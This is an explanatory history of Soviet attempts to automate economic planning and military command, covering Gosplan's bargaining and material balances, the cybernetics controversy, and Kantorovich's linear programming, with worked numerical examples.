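# Lessons from Soviet attempts to automate military command and state planning

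## How the Soviet economy and armed forces were run before computers

From the 1950s to the 1980s, scientists, planners and officers in the Soviet Union tried to hand parts of economic planning and military command to computers. The most ambitious civilian scheme was OGAS, a nationwide system through which the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov hoped to collect economic data and manage the economy. For the military, engineers built computers to guide missiles and help staffs prepare orders. In the early 1980s the KGB, the state security service, began a programme named RYAN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, partly with a computer model. A few years later the armed forces put into service Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. These projects were meant to take over work that clerks, engineers and officers had long done with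 paper, telephones and maps.

### From the enterprise to Gosplan

The Soviet state owned almost all of industry, and officials decided what each factory made and who received it. *Planning in the U.S.S.R*, Yevenko's official account for foreign readers, gives totals of more than 200,000 state enterprises and over 100,000 construction sites around 1960. An enterprise, such as a steelworks or a shoe factory, answered to an industrial ministry, usually through a branch office called a main administration. The ministry negotiated its plan with Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, which drew up the country's annual and five-year plans. The government had set up Gosplan in 1921. Gosplan worked under the Council of Ministers, and the leaders of the Communist Party had authority over them all. In 1957 the party leader Nikita Khrushchev replaced most of the industrial ministries with regional economic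 councils. His successors brought the ministries back in 1965.

No body above Gosplan had enough staff to redo its work. In *Soviet Planning Archives*, Markevich and Gregory (2003) studied the 1930s files of the Soviet government and its two largest industrial ministries. They put Gosplan's staff at about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s, when the party's Central Committee had a total staff of fewer than 400. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, set broad totals such as the output of heavy industry, the grain collections and the investment budget. Gosplan's specialists worked out the rest, and the government typically approved their draft with a few changes.

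By the 1970s Gosplan had close to fifty departments, according to a list in *Soviet Planning* (Kushnirsky, 1982). Kushnirsky compiled the list from memory after almost fourteen years at the Ukrainian branch of a Gosplan research institute. Most departments handled one branch of the economy, such as coal or shipbuilding. Others handled a single topic, such as wages, across all branches, and two coordinated the supply of materials and equipment. The staff included more engineers than economists.

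A separate agency, the State Committee for Material and Technical Supply (Gossnab), turned the plan into deliveries by matching each factory with suppliers of goods such as steel or bearings. (It existed from 1948 to 1953 and again from 1965; in between, Gosplan and other bodies did the job.) The Central Statistical Administration collected enterprises' production reports, which planners used to judge the old plan and draft the new one. The administration's statisticians also had to estimate how much of the electricity, nails or sugar went to factories and how much to households, since the plan treated the two uses separately. Kushnirsky doubted the precision of these estimates.

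### The planning year

According to Kushnirsky, in the first quarter of each year Gosplan worked out "control figures" for the next year, which were rough output targets and limits on labour, wages and materials. It had to do this while the previous year's accounts were still being prepared. In the second and third quarters, enterprises filled in the detail and sent their drafts up through the ministries, while Gosplan's departments made their own calculations. After the party and the government approved the plan, the targets went back down through the ministries to the enterprises.

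Much of the work along this chain was bargaining. Directors wanted low output targets and generous allocations of materials, because they faced penalties for missing targets and supplies often came late or short. Gosplan's experts knew this and distrusted what directors told them, with some reason, since false reporting was common. The ministries pressed their enterprises for more output, then took the enterprises' side before Gosplan. In the last weeks, ministers came in person day after day with diagrams and tables to ask for more resources, which Kushnirsky calls a siege. Gosplan kept a reserve for these visits, but it was never large enough to satisfy everyone. Planners could even bargain over population projections. For the 1976–80 plan, Ukrainian planners projected a larger population than Moscow did, because the republic's consumption fund depended on it, and the final figure was close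 to Moscow's.

Archives from the 1930s show how late plans could be. The ministry of heavy industry set out nineteen steps for preparing its 1939 plan. Markevich and Gregory found that by mid-September 1938 its main administrations had approved only 71.5 per cent of their enterprises' plans. Factories meanwhile worked from provisional output agreements and quarterly plans. The two historians regard the quarterly plans as the real operating plans of the economy, but these were late too. The Kuznetsk steelworks received its metal spike plan for the second quarter of 1937 three weeks into the quarter.

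Even when a plan did arrive, any office above the factory could change it at any moment. In early 1933 the Politburo tripled one region's allocation of vehicles after the distribution plan had been approved, then redirected 90 per cent of the cars to officials who supervised farming, which left little of the original plan. At a meeting in December 1946 the minister of the aviation industry complained that it was "better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". Stalin, by contrast, regarded a five-year plan as a first approximation and saw the freedom to revise it as a strength.

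In Yevenko's official account, approved targets bound everyone from the republics down to the single factory. The internal files are better evidence, and in them the targets stayed provisional for most of the year. The files cover mainly the 1930s and Kushnirsky's testimony covers 1965 to 1980, so neither describes the 1950s directly. But both describe the same bargaining, which seems unlikely to have stopped in between.

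### Material balances

Planners used material balances to keep the targets for different goods consistent. A material balance is a table that compares the planned sources of one good with its planned uses, in physical units such as tonnes. For steel, the sources are production, imports and stocks, and the uses include machine-building, construction, exports and additions to reserves. Producers and their ministries supplied the output figures, and planners estimated the uses from norms, which were standard amounts of an input per unit of output. Gosplan's electricity department, for example, collected every industrial department's planned output, multiplied it by the norms for power consumption and added up the demand.

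If the uses exceed the sources, somebody has to produce more or use less, and either remedy upsets other tables. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes 0.4 tonnes of coal to make, and that a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, in the form of rails, props and machinery for the mine. The government now wants 100 more tonnes of steel for final use, for bridges perhaps. Making it takes 40 tonnes of coal. Mining that coal takes 4 tonnes of steel, which nobody had counted, and those 4 tonnes take another 1.6 tonnes of coal. The corrections go on like this:

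| Round | Steel added (tonnes) | Coal added (tonnes) | Steel in all | Coal in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 104 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 104.16 | 41.664 |
| Without end | | | 104.17 | 41.67 |

Algebra gives the end point directly. If S is the extra steel and C the extra coal, both in tonnes, then S = 100 + 0.1C and C = 0.4S. Substituting the second equation into the first gives S = 100 + 0.04S, so S = 100/0.96, or about 104.2, and C is about 41.7.

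Each correction here is 4 per cent of the one before (0.4 times 0.1), so a planner who stops after two rounds is only slightly off. The corrections shrink more slowly when goods depend more heavily on one another. If producing a tonne of coal took a whole tonne of steel, the true requirement would be about 167 tonnes of steel, and three rounds would reach only 156.

By Kushnirsky's figures, the annual plan for 1981 had more than 2,000 balances, and a change in one could spread through a large number of industries and offices. Moscow sent control figures down to the enterprises, the enterprises sent drafts back up, and Moscow then sent down final targets without giving them a second chance to reply. Kushnirsky counts this as one and a half rounds. The final targets could look quite different from the ones directors had worked with. His count leaves out the work inside Gosplan, where departments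 also passed preliminary figures to one another and adjusted them informally, relying on experience and personal contacts.

Veduta, in *Some Lessons on Planning for the Twenty-First Century*, gives a different account of the industrialisation drive that began in the late 1920s. She writes that the rounds continued until the plan balanced to a set accuracy, and that it became binding only then. Veduta is a Moscow professor of planning who wants planning restored, and she seems to describe the method as its designers intended it. Her account does not fit the ministry files of the 1930s, which show factories working for months from draft plans.

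Planners could also deal with a mismatch by ordering a factory to manage with less or letting it substitute whatever material was available, which raised costs and lowered quality. Lin explains in *Material Balances* that they left the official prices of scarce goods unchanged and used a system of priorities to push the shortage onto less favoured sectors, typically those that made consumer goods. A shortfall of steel in the tables could therefore cause a shortage of refrigerators without affecting tank production.

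The tables also grouped different products together. Coal appeared as a single good, although power stations and coke ovens need different kinds, and Gosplan specified grades only after the government had approved the total. Direct calculations in physical units covered about 40 per cent of products. For the rest, someone had to split a total into its parts, and Kushnirsky points out that no mathematical method gives a unique way to do this.

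### The military chain of command

The armed forces also worked through a hierarchy. At the top, the General Staff in Moscow planned operations and turned the political leadership's decisions into orders. In wartime it would direct several fronts, each a group of armies under one commander. An army consisted of several divisions, and each division had roughly ten thousand soldiers or more, organized into several regiments. At every level, a staff helped the commander. Soviet writers called the work of gathering reports, making decisions and giving orders "troop control".

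Military staffs processed reports and prepared orders by hand. A regiment reported its position, losses, remaining ammunition and any enemy sightings by telephone, radio or courier. Officers at division headquarters logged the reports, drew them on a map in coloured pencil and wrote a summary for army headquarters, whose staff did the same for front headquarters. Other officers used printed tables and slide rules to work out how long a column would need to reach a river crossing, or how many shells a bombardment would require. The chief of staff presented the results, the commander decided, and the staff wrote out the orders, enciphered them where necessary and sent them down. Each headquarters below then began its own calculations. Soviet researchers later measured how long such work took.

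Kern (1981), in *Soviet Command and Control in an Historical Context*, describes an official doctrine of strict centralisation, the authority of a single commander at each level, and separate lines of party control that reached down to the lowest units. Kern was a US Army captain working from translations of openly published Soviet military writing, which is better evidence of what officers were supposed to do than of what they did. Soviet doctrine also held that an operational problem had a correct solution and that there was an optimal way to make every decision, which gave officers who believed it good reason to want a machine that could find the best answer faster. Kern thinks this belief encouraged automation.

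### Why both systems looked too slow

By the 1950s the economy was producing more kinds of goods, and the links between producers had multiplied. Veduta holds that manual planning could no longer make the many rounds of calculation this required. Arithmetic supports her, since 1,000 goods have a million possible links from input to output and 2,000 have four million. According to Kushnirsky, when Gosplan estimated demand for rolled metal without computers, it could take account of 2,500 products made from it. With computers it covered more than 9,000. But factories had also waited for their plans in the 1930s, when the list of goods was shorter, and a good part of that delay came from bargaining and from changes of mind higher up, which faster calculation would not have prevented.

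For the military the change came more suddenly. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the United States soon had its own. A bomber needed hours to fly between the two countries, but a missile needed only about half an hour. On the battlefield, a short-range nuclear rocket could destroy a regiment in one strike, and its launcher could then drive away. Officers therefore began to worry about the control cycle, the time from an event to the order that answers it. Suppose a report goes up through four headquarters, the order comes back down through the same four, and each holds the message for half an hour. The cycle then lasts four hours, not counting the time the top commanders need to decide. That might have been tolerable in 1944, but it was too slow to hit a launcher before it moved, and the ordinary chain of command was far too slow for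 a warning of incoming missiles.

Computers were an obvious remedy, but proposing them was politically awkward in the early 1950s. A Soviet dictionary of 1954 still defined cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations, as a "reactionary pseudo-science", according to *How Not to Network a Nation* (Gilbey, 2016), a review of Benjamin Peters's history of the Soviet networks. Within five years, by Veduta's dates, the field's founding book had been published in Russian and Gosplan had its own computing centre.

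| Date | Project or event |
|---|---|
| 1939 | Leonid Kantorovich publishes an early form of linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources |
| 1958 | Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* appears in Russian |
| 1959 | Gosplan sets up its Main Computing Centre |
| 1959 | Colonel Anatoly Kitov proposes a single computer network for the armed forces and the economy |
| 1961 | An experimental missile defence system under computer control destroys a ballistic missile warhead in a test |
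| 1962 | Viktor Glushkov's Institute of Cybernetics opens in Kiev |
| 1964 | Glushkov and the economist Nikolai Fedorenko argue in print for a nationwide system |
| Late 1960s | Gosplan begins a computer system for its own plan calculations |
| 1970 | The Politburo declines to back OGAS in full |
| 1981 | The KGB starts RYAN |
| 1982 | Satellites that watch for missile launches go on duty |
| 1985 | Perimeter enters service |

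## Cybernetics and the claim that society is a control system

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the word "cybernetics" and popularized it in a 1948 book. He held that control and communication work in much the same way in machines and animals. Three mathematicians with military connections gave Soviet readers their first sympathetic account of the theory in a 1955 article. Within seven years, Soviet writers were applying the theory to the whole national economy.

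### Control, feedback and information

Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov's *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (1956), a free Czech translation of that article, describes a control system as a regulator and the object it controls. The regulator sends control signals to the object and receives signals about the object's state, which are called feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of a room with its setting and switches the boiler on or off. The control signal needs far less energy than the process it sets in motion. The three mathematicians pointed out, for instance, that a telephone call can stop a factory.

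They used the American engineer Claude Shannon's measure of information. A message that picks out one of *n* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight carries three. When some messages are likelier than others, the average number of bits per message is H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), where each p is the probability of one message. Suppose a ministry asks its factories whether they met the plan. If yes and no are equally likely, each answer carries one bit. If the factories answer yes 99 times in 100, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, and the ministry usually learns very little from an answer.

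Feedback also has to arrive in time. Suppose a depot should hold 100 tonnes of steel but holds 80. A manager who sees the true stock each week orders 20 tonnes and reaches the target. If his figures are a week old, he orders another 20 tonnes in the second week because his report still shows 80. The stock rises to 120, he starts reducing it once the reports show the surplus, and from then on it swings between 80 and 120. Gosplan had a similar problem because it drafted each year's targets before it had the previous year's accounts.

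The Russian word *upravlenie* can refer to a thermostat controlling a room's temperature, a director managing a factory or a cabinet governing a country. The main administrations that stood between a ministry and its factories had the word in their name. It is also the U in ASU, the abbreviation for a computer system meant to help people run an enterprise, ministry or military unit. English writers usually translate ASU as "automated control system", but Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, prefers "automated systems of management". Both translations are correct because *upravlenie* covers both control and management.

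### The campaign against a "pseudo-science"

The press campaign began with the January 1950 cover of *Time*, which showed the Harvard Mark III, an early American computer, in military uniform. In May Boris Agapov, science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, mocked the American fascination with "thinking machines". In his *Nautilus* essay *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), the historian Slava Gerovitch concludes from the article that Agapov knew of cybernetics only from that issue of *Time*. After Agapov's article appeared, libraries withdrew Wiener's book, and later critics copied from Agapov. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii read Wiener's warning that automation would "devalue the human brain" as evidence that cyberneticians wanted to exterminate a large part of humanity.

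In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, Peters (2012) says he knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign against cybernetics. He thinks the campaign had more to do with America than with cybernetics, since genetics, relativity and a theory of chemical bonding received similar treatment.

The critics did have one serious point. In 1953 a writer who signed himself "Materialist" complained in *Voprosy filosofii*, the main philosophy journal, that cyberneticians extended the principles of computing machines to nature and society "without due regard for their qualitative peculiarities". The same equation can describe one aspect of two things that are otherwise entirely different. People in a society have interests and can read the regulator's orders before deciding how to respond. Wiener himself, whom the critics had not read, also doubted that his mathematics would work on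 society, because conditions seldom stayed stable long enough for anyone to gather the statistics.

Meanwhile, in the same month as the *Time* cover, the government secretly ordered two large electronic computers, one from the Academy of Sciences and one from a ministry. Both were used mainly for weapons design. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, shows that the critics did not object to this. They attacked comparisons between machines and people but praised Soviet computers as calculators. Computer engineers avoided such comparisons by writing "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information", and the Russian edition of Shannon's founding paper was titled *The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission*.

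In Gerovitch's view, this caution limited the computer's use, because a machine that was officially a giant calculator had no obvious place in economics or biology. Secrecy and a shortage of machines also kept computers out of these fields. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked on the Academy's machine in the mid-1950s, recalled that the nuclear scientists had it by day and the rocket designers by night, with "maybe five minutes" for the astronomers. In 1954 the engineer Nikolai Matiukhin argued at a Moscow institute that a socialist country should use computers to mechanise its planning as far as it could. Three years later he joined a group building an air defence network and went on to design military computers.

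### The rehabilitation

Anatoly Kitov, the colonel who would propose a national computer network in 1959, found Wiener's book in 1952 in the secret library of a design bureau. He won over his former teacher, Aleksei Lyapunov, and the two recruited Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician who had helped to build the atomic bomb and whose reputation protected them. By Peters's account, *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to print their article if the party gave permission. Party officials told them that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, though not overnight, and asked for public lectures first. The article appeared in August 1955, more than two years after Stalin's death.

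The three mathematicians argued that one theory could describe feedback in both nerves and machines, and that separate sciences were wasting effort by ignoring one another's results. They said the theory already had uses, including machine translation and reading devices for the blind. They rejected philosophers' claim that cybernetics was idealist, because trying to model the nervous system with electronic circuits was "deeply materialist". They even suggested that someone in the West might have spread the idealist reading on purpose to hold back Soviet science.

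The philosopher Ernest Kolman, who had a long record of denouncing mathematicians, supported them in the same journal. In a lecture the year before, he had asked why the enemy would pay for institutes and congresses on cybernetics if it were nonsense, when there were cheaper ways to make propaganda. His argument proves little about cybernetics, but it used fear of America, the critics' most effective appeal, to defend the field.

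Historians read the 1955 article differently. Gerovitch writes in *Nautilus* that its three authors made no attempt to reconcile cybernetics with official philosophy and simply pointed out that it worked. Peters writes that they combined it with Marxist materialism. The text, at least in its Czech version, supports Peters's reading.

Sobolev and colleagues were cautious about applying cybernetics to society. They defined it as the study of control and communication in machines and living organisms. They protested that the Soviet press had wrongly accused Wiener of extending it to the social sciences, and they repeated his doubts about doing so and did not dispute them. *On Certain Problems Concerning Cybernetics* (1962), an article translated from Russian, proposed a broader definition, "the science of the laws of control of complex dynamic systems", and included human society among the places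 where such systems exist.

Much of the growth happened under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who headed the Academy's new Council on Cybernetics from 1959. The council protected fields that had suffered under Stalin. Geneticists became "biological cyberneticians" and mathematical economists "economic cyberneticians". In October 1961, just before a party congress, the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a volume on what computers could do for medicine, transport, production and the economy. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), also by Gerovitch, quotes the new economists' description of the Soviet economy as "a complex cybernetic system" of interconnected control loops. The party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would build communism. Berg said in 1962 that computers "will solve the problem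 of continuous optimal planning and control".

Peters explains that cybernetics appealed to scientists tired of political oppression because it offered a language of supposedly neutral mathematics, and to officials because it let them hope for Stalin's degree of control without his violence. American officials believed the slogans too. Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned in October 1962 that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage. Gerovitch thinks the CIA analysts who raised the alarm had mistaken enthusiasm for policy.

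### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from such statements, the reformers' argument runs as follows:

1. An economy is a control system.
2. Control is the processing of information.
3. Computers process information better than offices do.
4. So computers should run the control of the economy.

The claim that an economy is a control system describes the Soviet case rather well. Moscow sent plans down as control signals, and reports came back up as feedback. But unlike a boiler controlled by a thermostat, a Soviet enterprise director had his own goal. He wanted a low target and shaped his reports accordingly, so he acted as a second regulator. Dmitry Pospelov, who led Soviet research on artificial intelligence, later reached a similar view of large systems such as seaports and cities. According to Kirtchik, he thought that nobody could state the purpose of such a system formally,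 so nobody could optimise it, and that some of its parts had free will.

A control system does not need a centre either. In the 1960s the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin and his colleagues studied simple automata that adjust to one another, and concluded that local coordination was often the better way to get many agents to act together. A reader who accepted all the claims about feedback could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion to Berg's and argued for leaving more decisions to the factories.

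The idea that control is the processing of information comes directly from the 1955 article, which describes a regulator as a device that turns information about the present into instructions for the future. This account is almost complete for a machine, because the wiring guarantees that the signal moves the valve. But it leaves out authority, which a factory depends on. A telephone call stops production only if the right person makes it, even though a stranger using the same words would transmit the same number of bits. Information theory has a similar gap when applied to reporting, because it treats error as random disturbance, while a director who inflates his output introduces error deliberately.

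Computers did arithmetic better than offices, as Gosplan's estimates of demand for rolled metal had shown, but offices also did work that nobody had reduced to arithmetic, such as judging which ministers were exaggerating and deciding who should receive less than they needed. Sobolev and colleagues had been careful to credit the machine only with error-free work on narrow tasks that a person had defined beforehand. They also noted that one failed part could stop the machine, whereas a brain survives the loss of some cells.

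The argument uses "control" in two senses. In the premises, it means holding a quantity at a given setting. In the conclusion, controlling an economy means choosing the settings, such as how much steel goes to tanks and how much to refrigerators, and then getting people to comply. This shift is easy to spot in English, where the wording moves from "control" to "management" to "government", but Russian can use the same noun throughout, which makes the argument look valid.

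A more modest argument still holds. The Soviet Union already had a central plan, which officials worked out by hand from figures that were months old. Faster processing would have helped them, just as fresh reports help the depot manager, without leaving the economy's goals to a computer. This argument supports the claim that planners would have been better informed if the reports were honest, but not that they would have achieved Berg's continuous optimal control.

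### Whether a machine could think, and whether it had to

Putting a computer in charge raised the question of whether it could think. Andrei Kolmogorov, the most eminent Soviet mathematician of the time, argued in a 1961 lecture that science could in principle model the mind. He said that a system with enough elements, each doing only arithmetic, could acquire properties that no element had. He strongly doubted that existing machines came close to this, and he ridiculed the idea that they wrote poetry. But he objected to colleagues who dismissed the question because machines lack dialectic, the movement through contradictions that Marxists saw in real thought.

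The engineer and science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov replied the same year with a story called "The Game". In it, 1,400 young mathematicians fill a stadium and pass ones and zeros to one another for several hours according to fixed rules. The organiser then tells them that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. He concludes that because none of them knew they were translating, a computer that does the same does not think. The American philosopher John Searle made a very similar argument famous in 1980 with his "Chinese room". Dneprov's story shows that the parts of a system can be ignorant of what the system is doing. It does not refute Kolmogorov's claim, which was about the whole system, because a brain can understand Portuguese even though no single neuron does.

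The Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov had a deeper objection. He held that thinking is a product of society, built up by generations of people working and talking together, and that nobody would find it by copying the workings of one brain. Kirtchik finds versions of this view among orthodox writers, dissenting writers and cyberneticians. Most cyberneticians settled on the position of the 1955 article, that a computer can no more replace the brain than a shovel can replace the hand. Germogen Pospelov, the retired air force general who organised the Soviet field of artificial intelligence (no relation to the field's theorist of the same surname), said that a chess match against a computer was a match between programmers. In 1986 he told the Academy that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", while asking it to set up a council on the subject.

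Soviet researchers in artificial intelligence came to define their subject largely as the control of large systems, and left the nature of thought to philosophers. A system can control something without thinking, as a thermostat controls a boiler.

The reply is sound for a boiler but gets weaker as the controlled object becomes more like a society, and Dmitry Pospelov's own research shows why. He believed that to control a seaport, a machine needed an internal model of the situation, including the rough notions that people use in practice, so he built logics with values such as "very far" and "neither far nor close". When the Academy discussed the field in 1987, its president said that automatic decisions had to be consistent with common sense. It is not obvious that a machine could have common sense about people without thinking.

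### How the bureaucracy absorbed the language

Gerovitch describes Soviet cybernetics as a reform movement that was co-opted. According to *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, scientists used the precise-sounding language of cybernetics against Stalinist dogma, but it became fashionable and merged with the official jargon it had challenged. The abstract of Gerovitch (2009), in *Ruling the World*, attributes the failure of the practical projects to the "hierarchical apparatus of power", although the visions behind them entered official doctrine.

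Peters puts more weight on the movement's own growth. Leading cyberneticians never agreed on what the subject was, with Kolmogorov basing it on information and Lyapunov on set theory. The information theorist Igor Poletaev complained in 1964 that it was turning into an "all-encompassing science of sciences". People also used the word loosely, and a biologist who had put a letter in the wrong envelope called the mix-up "a complete cybernetics". By 1967 the Academy's cybernetics had sections for transport, psychology and justice, which Peters thinks shared little beyond the name and an interest in computer models. He declines to call the result a failure, because much of Soviet science developed in the same way.

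Peters builds on Gerovitch's research, so the two accounts are not independent, but they are compatible. The vocabulary of cybernetics was so general that officials could adopt it without committing to anything in particular or giving up any power, and they already called their work *upravlenie*.

Kirtchik, who worked in the Academy's archives, shows that the absorption was incomplete. She rejects Gerovitch's suggestion that a Russian contempt for freedom of choice shaped Soviet artificial intelligence, and traces the field's concern with coordination partly to the failings of the planned economy. In 1984 Dmitry Pospelov and a former collaborator of Tsetlin's could still publish a popular book on decentralised control, *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*. But such ideas played little direct part in the attempts to reform the economy.

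The ministries did adopt the equipment. In the 1970s they installed computer systems for production control and planning on a huge scale, but each ministry built its own and none gave up authority. Gerovitch's *Nautilus* essay puts the number of documents circulating in the economy at about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The essay gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as rough. According to the same essay, a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to get approval to make an ordinary flat iron.

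## The optimal plan: linear programming and its limits

When Aksel Berg promised "continuous optimal planning", he assumed that planners could tell which plan was best. Material balances could not tell them, because they showed only whether the sources of each good covered its uses, and many plans could pass that test. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had published a way to choose among such plans in 1939, sixteen years before Soviet readers first saw a sympathetic account of cybernetics.

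### A question about plywood

Kantorovich (1912–1986) entered Leningrad University at fourteen and was a full professor at twenty-two. According to his autobiographical sketch for the Nobel Foundation, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, the laboratory of the Plywood Trust consulted him in 1938 about how to divide work among its machines. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, dates the consultation to 1937 and reprints the data. The trust had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. Peeling speed depended on both the machine and the kind of wood, and the trust wanted to peel as much wood as possible while keeping the five kinds in the proportions 10 : 12 : 28 : 36 : 14.

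The best plan in a problem like this lies at a corner of the set of possible plans, so in theory one can find it by listing the corners and comparing them. In practice there were far too many possibilities to check. A plan consists of 40 numbers, the share of each machine's time that goes to each wood. These numbers have to satisfy 12 equations. Eight make each machine's shares add up to its full working time, and four keep the output in proportion. At a corner, at most 12 of the 40 numbers are nonzero, and there are about 5.6 billion ways to choose 12 out of 40.

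Kantorovich instead gave each kind of wood a "resolving multiplier", a number that works like a price. Gardner shows the method on a small case with two machines and two woods, A and B, which the factory wants in equal amounts. In an hour, the first machine peels 10 units of either wood, and the second peels 20 of A or 40 of B. The planner starts by guessing a price of 5 for A and 3 for B, then assigns each machine the wood that earns more. The first machine peels A (50 against 30) and the second peels B (120 against 100). This yields 10 units of A and 40 of B, so the planner raises the price of A to 6, where the second machine earns 120 from either wood. If that machine divides the hour equally between them, it peels 10 of A and 20 of B, and the factory has 20 of each.

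This method solves the trust's own problem in seven rounds. By Gardner's data, the eight machines would have produced about 75.1 units if each had peeled all five woods in the required proportions. The optimal plan gives 78.7, nearly 5 per cent more. The Russian news site NeMoskva (2026) reports that the trust's productivity rose by 5 per cent, but that figure may well come from a calculation like this one rather than from measured output.

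Kantorovich soon found that the same mathematics applied to sowing land, cutting materials and routing freight, and he set it all out in a 1939 booklet with a print run of a thousand copies. The American mathematician George Dantzig developed the subject independently from 1947, and his simplex method could solve any problem of this kind. Kutateladze's *Linear Programming and Kantorovich Spaces* quotes Dantzig, who credits Kantorovich with being the first to see that broad classes of production problems shared one structure, but adds that he gave no general method of computing the answer. According to Boldyrev's *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024), economists gave Kantorovich more credit than operations researchers did, because they cared most about the economic meaning he had given to his multipliers. He shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with the economist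 Tjalling Koopmans.

### The general problem and a worked example

Linear programming is a method for finding the best value of a linear goal under linear limits on resources. Suppose a plan covers n products and m resources. Let xⱼ be the output of product j and cⱼ its value per unit. Let aᵢⱼ be the amount of resource i that one unit of product j takes, and bᵢ the amount of resource i available. The problem is to

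maximise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, with no output below zero.

Every such problem has a twin, called its dual, in which the unknowns are prices for the resources. With uᵢ as the price of resource i, the dual is to

minimise b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₘuₘ

subject to a₁ⱼu₁ + a₂ⱼu₂ + … + aₘⱼuₘ ≥ cⱼ for every product j, with no price below zero.

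The condition means that the resources in a unit of any product must cost at least as much as the product is worth. No product makes a profit at such prices, so no plan can be worth more than the total value of the resources at those prices. By the duality theorem, if a best plan exists, its value equals the lowest total possible in the dual problem.

Take a factory that makes desks and stools. A desk is worth 3 and uses two units of timber and one machine hour. A stool is worth 2 and uses one of each. The factory has 100 units of timber and 80 machine hours. With x desks and y stools, it wants to maximise 3x + 2y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 and x + y ≤ 80. Apart from making nothing, there are three corners to compare:

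| Desks | Stools | Timber used | Hours used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 180 |

The dual is to minimise 100u + 80v, where u is the price of timber and v the price of an hour, subject to 2u + v ≥ 3 and u + v ≥ 2. The solution is u = 1 and v = 1, which gives a total of 180. These prices also prove that the plan is the best, because the value of any plan, 3x + 2y, equals (2x + y) + (x + y), and the two sums cannot exceed 100 and 80 respectively.

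The prices in the solution are shadow prices, each measuring the gain in the plan's goal from one more unit of a scarce resource. With 101 units of timber, the factory would make 21 desks and 59 stools, worth 181. With 81 hours of machine time, it would make 19 desks and 62 stools, also worth 181. Each resource therefore has a shadow price of 1, but only within limits. Below 80 units of timber, each extra unit is worth 2. Once the factory has 160 units, more timber is worth nothing because only machine time limits production.

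### What shadow prices are for, and why economists distrusted them

Shadow prices let a manager judge a proposal without recalculating the plan. If a proposed shelf is worth 3.5 and takes one unit of timber and three hours, the manager can see that the same resources would earn 4 if used for desks and stools, and refuse. If a supplier offers timber at 0.8, the factory should buy. In Gardner's reading, Kantorovich's main economic insight is that an optimal plan cannot be separated from its prices, because even a plan written entirely in tonnes implies a set of prices, and managers who maximise profit at different prices will depart from the plan.

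Someone still has to set the quantities, because desks and stools both break even at the shadow prices. A manager who looked only at profit would have no reason to make 20 of one and 60 of the other.

Orthodox Soviet economists objected to giving timber any value at all. Marx's labour theory holds that labour alone creates value, but Kantorovich's equations treated labour as one scarce resource among several. Vershik (2007), a former student of Kantorovich, recalls in *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* that this issue annoyed his opponents most. Shadow prices on land and capital looked like rent and interest. The mathematics was also suspect because of its association with foreign economics. Kantorovich recalled that the statistician Boris Yastremskii told him at a wartime meeting in Gosplan that the person who talked about an optimum was "the fascist Pareto", meaning the Italian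 economist Vilfredo Pareto. Kantorovich later renamed his multipliers "objectively determined valuations". Vershik thinks this was clever, because Marxists had no defence against the word "objectively".

Accounts differ on how much the ideology mattered. Katsenelinboigen (1986), in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, does not consider it a serious obstacle. He took part in the movement for its first fifteen years and found the leaders cynical enough to accept anything that promised to strengthen them, since a scholar could find a line in Marx or Lenin to support almost any view. Gosplan's behaviour in 1954 does not fully support either side. *In the service of plenty* (Boldyrev and Düppe, 2020) recounts that its economists objected that Kantorovich's valuations contradicted the labour theory and that the calculations would need too much information. But they accepted his methods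 for transport and for cutting materials, as long as local and industrial authorities used them, not national planners. They probably would not have allowed even this if they had thought the mathematics itself heretical, so they seem to have been protecting national planning and prices.

### Cutting, transport and steel

The first success was in cutting steel sheets. From 1948 to 1950 the geometer V. A. Zalgaller, working under Kantorovich, calculated how a Leningrad carriage works should cut its sheets. A sheet can be cut into parts in many patterns, and the problem is to decide how many sheets to cut by each pattern so that the works gets the parts it needs from the least steel. Kantorovich wrote that this saved material but gave no figure. Gardner repeats a story from Katsenelinboigen that scrap fell by half. In the story, steel plants in the region then ran short of scrap metal, the Leningrad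 party summoned Kantorovich for alleged sabotage, and the military rescued him because it needed him for the atomic programme. The story is second-hand, and if a tenth of the steel had been going to waste, halving the scrap would have saved only a twentieth of the steel.

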